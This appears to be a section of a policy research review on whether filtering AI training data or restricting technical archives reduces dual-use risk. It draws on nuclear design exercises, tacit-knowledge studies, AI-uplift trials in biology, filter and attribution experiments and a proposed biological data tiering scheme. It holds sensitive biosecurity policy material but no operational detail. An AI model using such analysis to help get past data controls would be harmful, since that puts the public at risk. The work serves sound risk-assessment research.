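Filtering a model or restricting an archive prevents harm only if the missing text would have made a difference. Two exercises from before AI tested how far people could get with public documents, and recent trials have tested how much language models help people who already have the internet. People have got a long way on paper using public text, but much less far in a laboratory.

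### Two designs from public sources

In 1964, what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country that might build a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the surviving records. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to produce a credible weapon design using only public literature and unclassified computer support. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left the following year. The experiment had no comparison group. The physicists reported to a supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could give them a hint.

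The remaining two completed their design and put it through a "hypothetical test", without an explosion, in April 1967. A State Department notice called the result workable. James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the project's report, told the participants that the weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the experiment proved so much. In the few public passages of the laboratory's own critique, the reviewers' calculations disagreed with the participants' figures, and the reviewers considered the participants' confidence unwarranted. Wellerstein argues that there is no evidence the design was a success, but he does not claim it was a failure. A more recently declassified briefing by Frank calls the experiment a success,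 but the technical grounds for that verdict are still secret.

The participants were also far from typical readers. Frank told an audience that the three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and that not just any three physicists could have done what they did. They worked inside a weapons laboratory and used unclassified reports from its library, so they could find relevant material much more easily than an outsider could have. When the government later released the project's report, it removed the bibliography, even though every item in it had been public. Officials evidently thought that knowing which documents to read was valuable.

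In the mid-1970s, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips, working alone, tried to design a plausible nuclear bomb from public information. He wanted to show that a student could do it and that governments should therefore guard nuclear material more closely. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised his paper and gave him no secret information. Phillips read books and declassified reports but also telephoned companies, so his project was not purely a test of documents.

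Dyson gave the paper an A. Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article in Princeton's alumni magazine, reports that French and Pakistani callers asked for copies, which Phillips refused to provide, and that the campus argued for months about whether the design would work. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was too rough for that question to mean anything. He was alarmed by how quickly a twenty-year-old had gathered the information. The grade was for student research, and the case is better evidence about finding information than about using it.

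Neither exercise required anyone to build anything. A design on paper is a prediction about how a device will behave, and Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers came to trust such predictions only after thousands of test explosions. Someone would also have to obtain the nuclear material, make the parts and assemble them safely. The Livermore report assumed that its imaginary country had the necessary factories, and estimated that running them would cost about $10 million a year and require several hundred people.

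### Programmes that had the documents

In the same briefings, Frank made the broader point that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Many people after the Second World War believed instead that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in 1995 from the history of nuclear weapons design. In a passage quoted by Physics Today, they contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into "words or symbols" and therefore store and copy. In The Independent, they write that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected designing a bomb to be easy once they had enough nuclear material. One eminent physicist advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory eventually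 needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The early history of Livermore comes closest to a test of what documents can achieve without experience. Dennis describes it in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two nuclear tests failed. However, they had deliberately tried new designs and materials, so the failures do not show whether following the documents closely would have worked.

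Soviet scientists had documents from a spy inside the Manhattan Project, yet they took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had. Dennis attributes this to the need to build a whole industry and relearn its practices. But nobody knows how long the work would have taken without the documents, which may have saved years. Most of the historical evidence has the same limitation, because each programme happened only once.

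Physics laboratories had similar trouble building the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator with peaceful uses. The Berkeley group that invented it published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without hiring somebody from Berkeley. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower and more expensive, with more failures early on.

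Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, makes a stronger version of the argument about biological weapons in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Much of her evidence comes from interviews with people who worked in the former American and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility whose staff were already leading experts in civilian biology. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced people training them. American scientists, who had no such trainers, told her it took them about two decades.

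She also asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could do what they had done. At first they said it would be easy. When she had them go through the process one stage at a time, they kept remembering skills the group would need, and several changed their minds. People who have a skill may therefore be poor judges of how much of it their documents contain.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, review the book and explain that written procedures are incomplete because scientists usually adapt them to their own laboratories and rarely record the changes. The American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites. The work behind one eight-page journal article, which raised fears that others could copy it, took ten years of preparation and four years of research.

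According to Eden and colleagues, these programmes suffered from political interference, secrecy, poor management and staff who faked results, as well as missing experience. A well-run small team might avoid some of these problems, but it would have fewer specialists to learn from.

### Whether a model can replace experience

The main reply to this argument is that a language model does more than supply documents. It can explain an unfamiliar term, suggest why an attempt failed and adjust its advice to the equipment a person has. Suppose a novice repeats the measurements in the 1954 corrosion report and every sample loses too much weight. Given a photograph, a model might suggest that the cleaning step is removing sound metal as well as rust-like deposits, a problem the report's author might never have thought to mention.

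According to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes two kinds of skill: those that people could describe but usually notice only when working together, and those that are too unconscious or complex to put into words. A model could plausibly help with the first kind, especially if its training data include many accounts of things going wrong. It would have more trouble teaching the second, such as how hard to press or what a healthy sample looks like, though photographs and videos may help.

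Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a common method for copying DNA. In the early years of PCR, a laboratory often depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine and need only learn to run it. Eden and colleagues ask whether newer gene-editing tools will also make tacit knowledge less important, and think the answer depends on which skills a tool still requires.

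Models have much of the written knowledge. In an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, a senior author of the largest laboratory trial reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The questions did not test whether a beginner could describe a problem well enough to get the right advice, or carry out that advice. Testing those abilities requires trials with people.

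### Trials on paper and in the laboratory

RAND, a research institute, published one of the first comparisons in early 2024. Participants planned hypothetical biological attacks on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The model made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved greatly and some participants lost time when the model refused their requests.

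Laboratory trials are harder to run. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos gave laboratory work to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Some had only the internet, and others also had a reasoning model from OpenAI. The people with the model seemed to do somewhat better, but with so few participants the difference could easily have been due to chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in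 using AI before the assignment.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to complete five dual-use biology tasks. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
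| Completed the core task with the most successes | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (not statistically significant) |
| Estimated success on a typical task, from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The interval in the first row runs from less than a quarter of the success rate to more than two and a half times as much, so nine successes in total are too few to estimate the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

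The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combines the results from all five tasks. It suggests a modest benefit, with a probability of about 86 percent that AI helped at all. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than a planned analysis. The estimate is also for the average task, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on a particular one.

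Other results also suggested that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. On the core task with the most successes, the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group completed that task, compared with 63 percent of the internet group. This difference was statistically significant, but leaving out people who dropped out can make two randomly assigned groups less comparable.

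Participants' behaviour fits the tacit-knowledge argument fairly well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that text describes badly. On the one task with enough successes to compare, people who used the models more did not succeed more often. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some work but often made errors in specialized details that beginners could not easily notice. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models helped less, while people without AI increasingly thought the models would have helped.

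The researchers had expected the most frequently completed core task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher, AI or messages to experts. Some tacit skills may therefore be easier to learn from public material than specialists assume, at least with good equipment and unlimited attempts.

### Larger effects on a screen

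AI made a much bigger difference in tasks that participants could do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

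The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Participants apparently failed to ask for, recognize or keep the best answers. Better training or easier software could therefore increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

The 4.16 ratio on screen and the 1.42 ratio in the laboratory measure different outcomes on different tasks, and a ratio can be large simply because the comparison group got very few answers right. The gap between them therefore does not establish that tacit knowledge made the difference, though it is consistent with the division between understanding a text and acting on it.

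Most of these participants were beginners, but an old technical report may matter more to specialists, who are more likely to notice a wrong answer and to have the skills that a document leaves out. A trial in which beginners fail therefore gives little reassurance about a trained person who lacks only one piece of information. Anthropic has tested trained biologists on written plans. In a 2026 system card, it reported that those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though none of the plans was fully viable.

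Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But their participants could work only during scheduled sessions over eight weeks, with models no newer than August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What an internet control group measures

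These controlled trials compared groups that differed only in access to AI, so any difference in results probably came from that access. Hong and colleagues let the internet group use search engines, public databases, preprint servers and online textbooks, but blocked AI tools and AI summaries in search results. Both groups could therefore open every old report that a library had scanned and put online.

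The trials measure how much a model helps someone who already has access to the internet, including its archives. They cannot measure how much the archives helped, because every group had access to them. Digitized reports could therefore be harmful even if a trial found little uplift from AI, and a large uplift would not show that the archives caused it.

The internet group's results offer some indirect evidence. These participants had a working laboratory and free access to a vast amount of text, yet 93 percent did not complete the core tasks. Public text was clearly not enough for beginners with eight weeks, though it could have been necessary for the few who succeeded.

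Tasks in modern biology are also a poor test of whether old documents help. Someone learning a current laboratory method can find recent papers, manufacturers' instructions and videos, and has little reason to open a typescript from the 1950s. Hong and colleagues kept records of participants' searches, and similar records could show how often people opened archival technical literature and whether they then succeeded. But people who look for old reports may already be more skilled, so even a strong correlation between opening them and succeeding would not show that the reports helped.

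### A trial that could separate archives from AI

To measure what archives contribute, researchers would have to vary access to archives as well as to AI. They could use a harmless task whose best instructions appear only in old reports. Participants might prepare samples of an obsolete copper alloy, expose them to salt water for a month and measure how fast they corrode. Participants would succeed if their result came close to a professional laboratory's result for the same alloy.

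The trial would randomly assign people to four groups, all using the same collection of scanned reports. Two groups would get only page images and a short catalogue, and the other two would get accurate text and a good search tool. One group in each pair would also have a language model. The table gives invented success rates.

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Page images and catalogue only | 10% | 20% |
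| Searchable archive | 20% | 50% |

With these numbers, the effects would be:

- Adding a model when the archive is searchable: 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.
- Making the archive searchable for people without a model: 20 − 10 = 10 points.
- Making the archive searchable for people with a model: 50 − 20 = 30 points.
- Extra benefit from having both: 30 − 10 = 20 points.

A trial whose control group uses the ordinary internet would measure only the 30-point gain from adding the model. It would not show that the same model adds just 10 points when the archive is hard to search. The most useful figure for decisions about digitization is the extra 20 points from combining the model with a searchable archive, which no existing trial measures.

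Estimating that figure requires a large trial. Each group would need about 7.84 × 0.66 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 130 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra benefit of 20 points at the usual standard of significance. The 7.84 reflects the chosen chance of detection and standard of significance, and the 0.66 reflects the random variation expected in the four groups. The trial would need about 520 people in total, more than three times as many as the trial by Hong and colleagues.

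The researchers would also have to keep the model from undoing the difference between the groups. The model might have memorized the reports during training, so they would first need to test it on questions about the alloy without showing it the documents. They would also need to block access to other copies on the web. In the groups with only page images, participants would be allowed to show the model individual pages but not the whole collection, because an agent could transcribe the collection and build its own index.

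The result would be more useful if the researchers recorded separately whether participants found the right report, copied its measurements correctly, wrote a sound plan and got an accurate corrosion rate. If the searchable archive improved the plans but not the final measurements, finding the text would not have been the main obstacle to the practical work.

The trial should include experienced metalworkers or laboratory technicians as well as beginners, with enough of each to analyse them separately. If researchers could recruit only one group, technicians would be the better choice for studying archives, because they can already clean and weigh a sample and may lack only the written information.

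## Evidence on which kinds of archive matter

No published study appears to rank kinds of archive by hazard. Such a study would need to measure the dual-use content of released reports, patents, manuals, journal papers and biological datasets, then test how much each one helps someone who already has the others. The nearest evidence comes from a filtering experiment in which the removed material was counted, and from methods that trace a model's abilities back to its training text. There is also a detailed proposal for grading biological data by risk. This work all deals with modern science, so it applies to old paper records only by analogy.

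### What one filter removed, by source

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues broke down by source the documents removed from the last phase of training, which used about 89 million documents.

| Source | Documents (millions) | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 31.1 | 35% | 23% |
| Instruction-following exercises | 28.6 | 32% | 17% |
| General web pages | 20.5 | 23% | 50% |
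| Wikipedia | 6.2 | 7% | 7% |
| StackExchange, a question-and-answer site | 2.5 | 3% | 3% |
| Science questions with worked answers | 0.06 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The filters removed scientific papers and web pages at a higher rate than other documents. These sources supplied 58 percent of all documents but the vast majority of those removed. Most scientific papers still remained. The weak filter removed about 4.4 million documents in this phase, and even if all of them had been scientific papers, 86 percent of the papers would have stayed.

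This result partly reflects how the team built the experiment. The team used biomedical papers to teach the filter its subject, so the filter was best at recognizing other biomedical papers. The team's training mix also had more scientific text than the one it was based on, because the team wanted the unfiltered model to do well on the biology questions. The mix had no separate category for patents, manuals or government reports, so any that appeared on ordinary web pages would count as web text. The breakdown therefore cannot show that archival technical literature contains less dual-use material than journals do.

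Counting documents also hides differences in length. The scientific papers averaged about 370 tokens, so most of them were probably just abstracts. The 1954 corrosion report, at around 50,000 tokens, would be more than 130 times as long but still count as one document.

The strong and weak filters mostly removed the same papers and web pages, but they often differed on StackExchange, where most of the removals were probably false alarms. The overlap on papers is only mildly reassuring, because the same biomedical papers shaped both the keyword list and the classifier.

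*SHRED* (2026), a paper on making models forget, gives another reason not to blame a single kind of source. It examined whether the answers to the WMDP questions come from the texts supplied with the benchmark. For biology, 92.9 percent of the correct answers shared at least one word of seven or more characters with those texts, but many of the matches were coincidences. For cybersecurity, only 46.1 percent did. The test is crude, because an answer made up of short words or numbers could never match. Still, *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the supplied texts. Removing one class of document would leave that knowledge in place.

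A developer with a broader corpus could produce a much better comparison if it labeled documents by class, counted removals per million tokens, and had experts check a random sample from each class. But developers disclose little about their filters, as O'Brien and colleagues complained.

### Tracing an ability to its training text

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data affected a model's behavior (*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, 2025). In principle, it could show whether a model's dual-use knowledge came from journals, patents or old reports. It identifies text by its estimated effect on the model, unlike a filter, which only finds text that resembles its examples.

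The simplest way to measure a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. But that effect depends on which other documents are in the training data, so a complete answer would require a training run for every combination of documents. For 30 documents, that is 2³⁰, or more than a billion runs, so researchers use approximations.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these approximations by retraining a small language model 400 times and comparing each method's predictions with the actual results. A score of 1 would mean that a method ranked the effects perfectly.

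| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run, traced backwards | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved versions of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One saved version | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One saved version, with compressed data | 0.18 |

The most accurate method needs records that outsiders rarely have. TrackStar, the method that scales best to large corpora, was the least accurate. Quirke and colleagues recommend methods like MAGIC for filtering safety-relevant data, because mistakes there matter more.

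The researchers also applied MAGIC to dual-use knowledge. They trained the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* further on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from the WMDP proxy papers, then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had helped the model with the biology questions. Repeating the training without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10 percent raised it by only 0.003.

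Attribution can therefore find text that teaches a dual-use subject, at least in a short training run on selected papers. But this experiment did not cover a pretraining corpus, and nearly all of its relevant text came from one kind of source. Quirke and colleagues also include sample settings for using TrackStar to trace the same questions through a large public training mix, but report no results. Adding up TrackStar's scores by source would be a first step towards comparing archives.

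An archive full of repeated material might look harmless when it isn't, because these methods assume that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. If fifty documents give the same measurement, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero. Yet removing all fifty could erase the measurement from the model's knowledge. A developer could check for this by training one model without the whole class of documents.

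*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that tracing risky capabilities to particular training examples could help developers choose safer data, but warns that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. A developer accused of training on hazardous reports would have a motive to do this, so a fair comparison should use several methods, named in advance.

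Attribution also covers only what a model learned in training, not what an agent finds and reads later.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal for grading data by risk comes from biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposed a five-tier system called Biosecurity Data Levels. The proposal followed a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. After the conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on some biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) set out the tiers and their restrictions in full.

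A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could reasonably be expected to learn from it. A dataset about a dangerous virus could get a low level if a model would learn little of concern from it. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open to anyone | None required |
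| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities | Hardware security keys, watermarks |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use | A secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance | The same environment with stricter checks |

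In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Models trained there on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there, because a model can retain much of what it learned from the data.

The vast majority of biological data falls under Level 0 and would stay completely open. The rules would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can recall data already downloaded. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that legitimate researchers should have access to restricted data, but that nobody should post it where downloads are anonymous. Pannu also said that developers currently have to guess which data to leave out because they have no expert-backed guidance.

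Bloomfield and colleagues describe their tiers as preliminary. They assume the riskiest data are those that link a virus's genetic changes to its behaviour, because genetic sequences alone rarely reveal how a virus will behave. But some recent models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, level 1 data could become more sensitive than their level suggests.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had already raised the broader objection that researchers cannot easily tell which details in a dataset lead a model to a particular prediction. They therefore cannot identify in advance the few data points whose removal would prevent risky predictions while preserving useful ones. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the National Academies considered impractical and likely to hinder research.

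This objection applies more strongly to deleting data than to controlling access, since approved scientists could still train on restricted data. Later experiments with protein models also weaken it somewhat, because leaving out viral proteins barely affected performance on other proteins. But some viral data are useful for medicine, and the National Academies give the example of predicting the safety of the harmless viruses used to deliver vaccines. Broad access tiers would slow some of that work.

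### Would controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), considers how the proposal would have affected the early weeks of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Vaccine companies used such data to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

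According to the post, many of those studies might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The genome would probably have been at level 1, where the proposed controls are much lighter, so the laboratory studies that followed would have had the greatest delays.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. For other cases, they want guaranteed deadlines for decisions on classification and access, and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They point to problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal.

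These provisions address the complaint about slow committees better than the one about timing. In early January 2020, nobody knew that the outbreak would become a pandemic, so a panel would have had very little evidence for deciding whether it was significant. Even a two-week deadline would have been harmful. A default rule might help, such as keeping data on a newly discovered pathogen open unless a panel objects, but it would release the data when the world had no vaccine or treatment. The post, which is otherwise favourable to the proposal, also says that open data are most useful early in an outbreak, when the security case for restricting them is strongest.

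### Applying the scheme to old text

Biosecurity Data Levels would need several changes before an archive could use them. Their criterion suits a dataset of many thousands of measurements, from which a model can learn a general pattern. A model seldom learns a rare fact from a single old report in training, but it can easily use that fact when a search tool supplies the page. A criterion for archives should therefore also cover what a person or an AI agent could do with the document.

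The restriction to new data can still cover archives, because scanning a report for the first time has much the same effect as creating new data. If the corrosion report exists only as one bound copy and one sheet of microfiche, its holders control who reads it and how until a library posts the scan. A collection about to go online is therefore in the same position as a dataset about to be released.

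Classifying an archive would be harder than classifying new biological data. Under the biological scheme, the scientist leading a project would propose a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review it. The people who wrote a 1954 report are mostly dead, and few archivists are specialists in its subject. An archive with millions of pages would need software to select documents for expert review, and that software would have the same trouble with outdated terms and bad OCR as a training filter.

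The procedural rules would transfer more easily. Clear definitions, a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome, a deadline and a right to appeal would have helped the historians who found files missing from the shelves of the National Archives. These rules would also make it harder for an agency to restrict a report just because it is embarrassing.

All of Us, an NIH health research programme, offers access that falls between full release and full restriction. Researchers can analyse people's records inside the programme's own system but cannot take individual records out. Once their institution has signed an agreement and they have completed training, they do not need approval for each new study. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed, according to the National Academies. An archive could similarly let accredited readers search and read sensitive scans without letting them download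 the whole collection.

The All of Us research program forbids researchers from taking a trained model out of its system, and the National Academies doubt that the program is a good template for data meant to train AI.

Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposed replacing US agencies' incompatible rules on biological data with a single tiered framework, starting with a pilot led by the Department of Energy. The department also holds one of the largest collections of old technical reports, but the proposal covers only biological data.

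### Criteria for comparing archives

The closest precedent for judging public information by category is a study of map data. After September 2001, two US mapping agencies asked RAND whether their published data could help someone attack an airport, a tunnel or another important site. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) examined 629 federal datasets that seemed likely to describe such sites. They asked whether each was useful to an attacker, whether the same information was available elsewhere, and whether the security benefit of restricting it would outweigh the harm to the public.

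Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets, or at most 37, appeared useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent, or at most 6, appeared both useful and unique, and agencies had already stopped publishing them. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. They noted that planning an attack required recent, detailed information that maps rarely contain, and that attackers could often find what they needed by visiting a site or reading trade journals.

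Those percentages do not carry over to technical reports, partly because maps go out of date as buildings change, while a good measurement of a metal's properties can stay correct for a century. The study also dates from a time when combining hundreds of sources took a lot of human work. But the question about uniqueness is probably the most important one Baker and colleagues asked, because it cut the number of worrying datasets from dozens to a handful.

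For archives, five criteria seem most useful:

- Uniqueness: does the information appear in any other document?
- Legibility: can current software read the text, tables and drawings accurately?
- Specificity: does the document give exact values and procedures, or only general principles?
- Continuing relevance: does the information still apply to materials and equipment that people can get?
- Existing copies: how many copies are already outside the archive's control?

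The rarity of a document is easy to confuse with the rarity of the information in it. A corrosion report might survive in two hundred libraries and still be the only source for a particular measurement. Or it might survive in a single copy even though a textbook has reprinted all its results.

The first four criteria affect how much a document could add to someone's abilities. A low rating on any one of them can greatly reduce the concern. For example, an exact procedure is of little use if it depends on a machine that no longer exists. The number of copies mainly affects whether restricting the document would achieve anything.

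The table applies the criteria to five classes of source. Its entries are judgements about typical documents, not measurements, and documents within each class vary widely.

| Class | Uniqueness | Legibility | Specificity | Continuing relevance | Copies outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released government reports | Often high | Low to medium for old scans | Often high | Mixed | Few if only on paper or film, many once online |
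| Patents | Medium | High for recent text, lower for old page images | Medium | Mixed | Very many |
| Manuals | Medium | Medium, with many drawings | High, but for particular equipment | Often low | Varies |
| Journal literature | Low for established results | High for recent papers | Medium, since methods are often shortened | High for recent work | Very many |
| New biological datasets | High | Very high | High | High | Few before release |

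Access controls are most useful for new biological datasets, which rate highly on the first four criteria and exist in few copies before release. Government reports that exist only on paper or film come next, because an archive can still review them before putting them online. Controls are much less useful for patents and journals, which are already in many libraries, databases and training collections.

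This order ranks archives by how much difference restricting access would make, which may not match how dangerous they are. Journals, which repeat the same findings many times, probably supply more of the dual-use knowledge in today's models than old reports do.

Some of these ratings will change as better OCR makes old reports more legible. The ratings also don't account for what someone could learn by combining reports, so reviewers would need to rate combinations as well as single reports.

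### How copies affect a filter

The number of copies matters for filters as well as for archives. Suppose a developer wants to keep one report out of a training corpus, and its filter catches each copy independently with probability 0.95. The chance that it catches all *n* copies is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

- One copy: 1 − 0.95 = 5 percent.
- Ten copies: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.
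- Fifty copies: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

To bring the risk for fifty copies back down to 5 percent, the filter would have to catch each copy about 99.9 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to catch and that missing one doesn't make the filter more likely to miss another. Real copies are unlikely to meet these assumptions. A filter with fixed rules treats identical files identically, so it would catch all fifty or miss all fifty, and the risk would stay at 5 percent. Copies from different scanners contain different OCR errors, which makes the results more independent. But they share the same vocabulary, so a filter that lacks the old name for a material could miss it in every copy.

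Suppose 90 percent of reports use familiar terms, and the filter catches each copy of them 99 percent of the time. If the other 10 percent use outdated terms and the filter catches each copy of those only 59 percent of the time, the average catch rate is still 95 percent.

| Copies | Independent, all equally easy to catch | Some reports harder to catch | Identical files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
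| 10 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | 5% |

A filter's average catch rate is not enough to predict whether a widely copied report will get through. A developer would also need to know whether the filter makes the same mistake on every copy of a report. The developer could test this by scanning several copies of a harmless report with different equipment and comparing the filter's results. Removing duplicates first would help with exact copies but may miss versions with very different OCR errors.

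A copy that gets through also matters less in training than in search, because search needs only one copy. With fifty copies and independent errors, 2.5 would get through on average. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned a fact from so few appearances, although larger models sometimes do.
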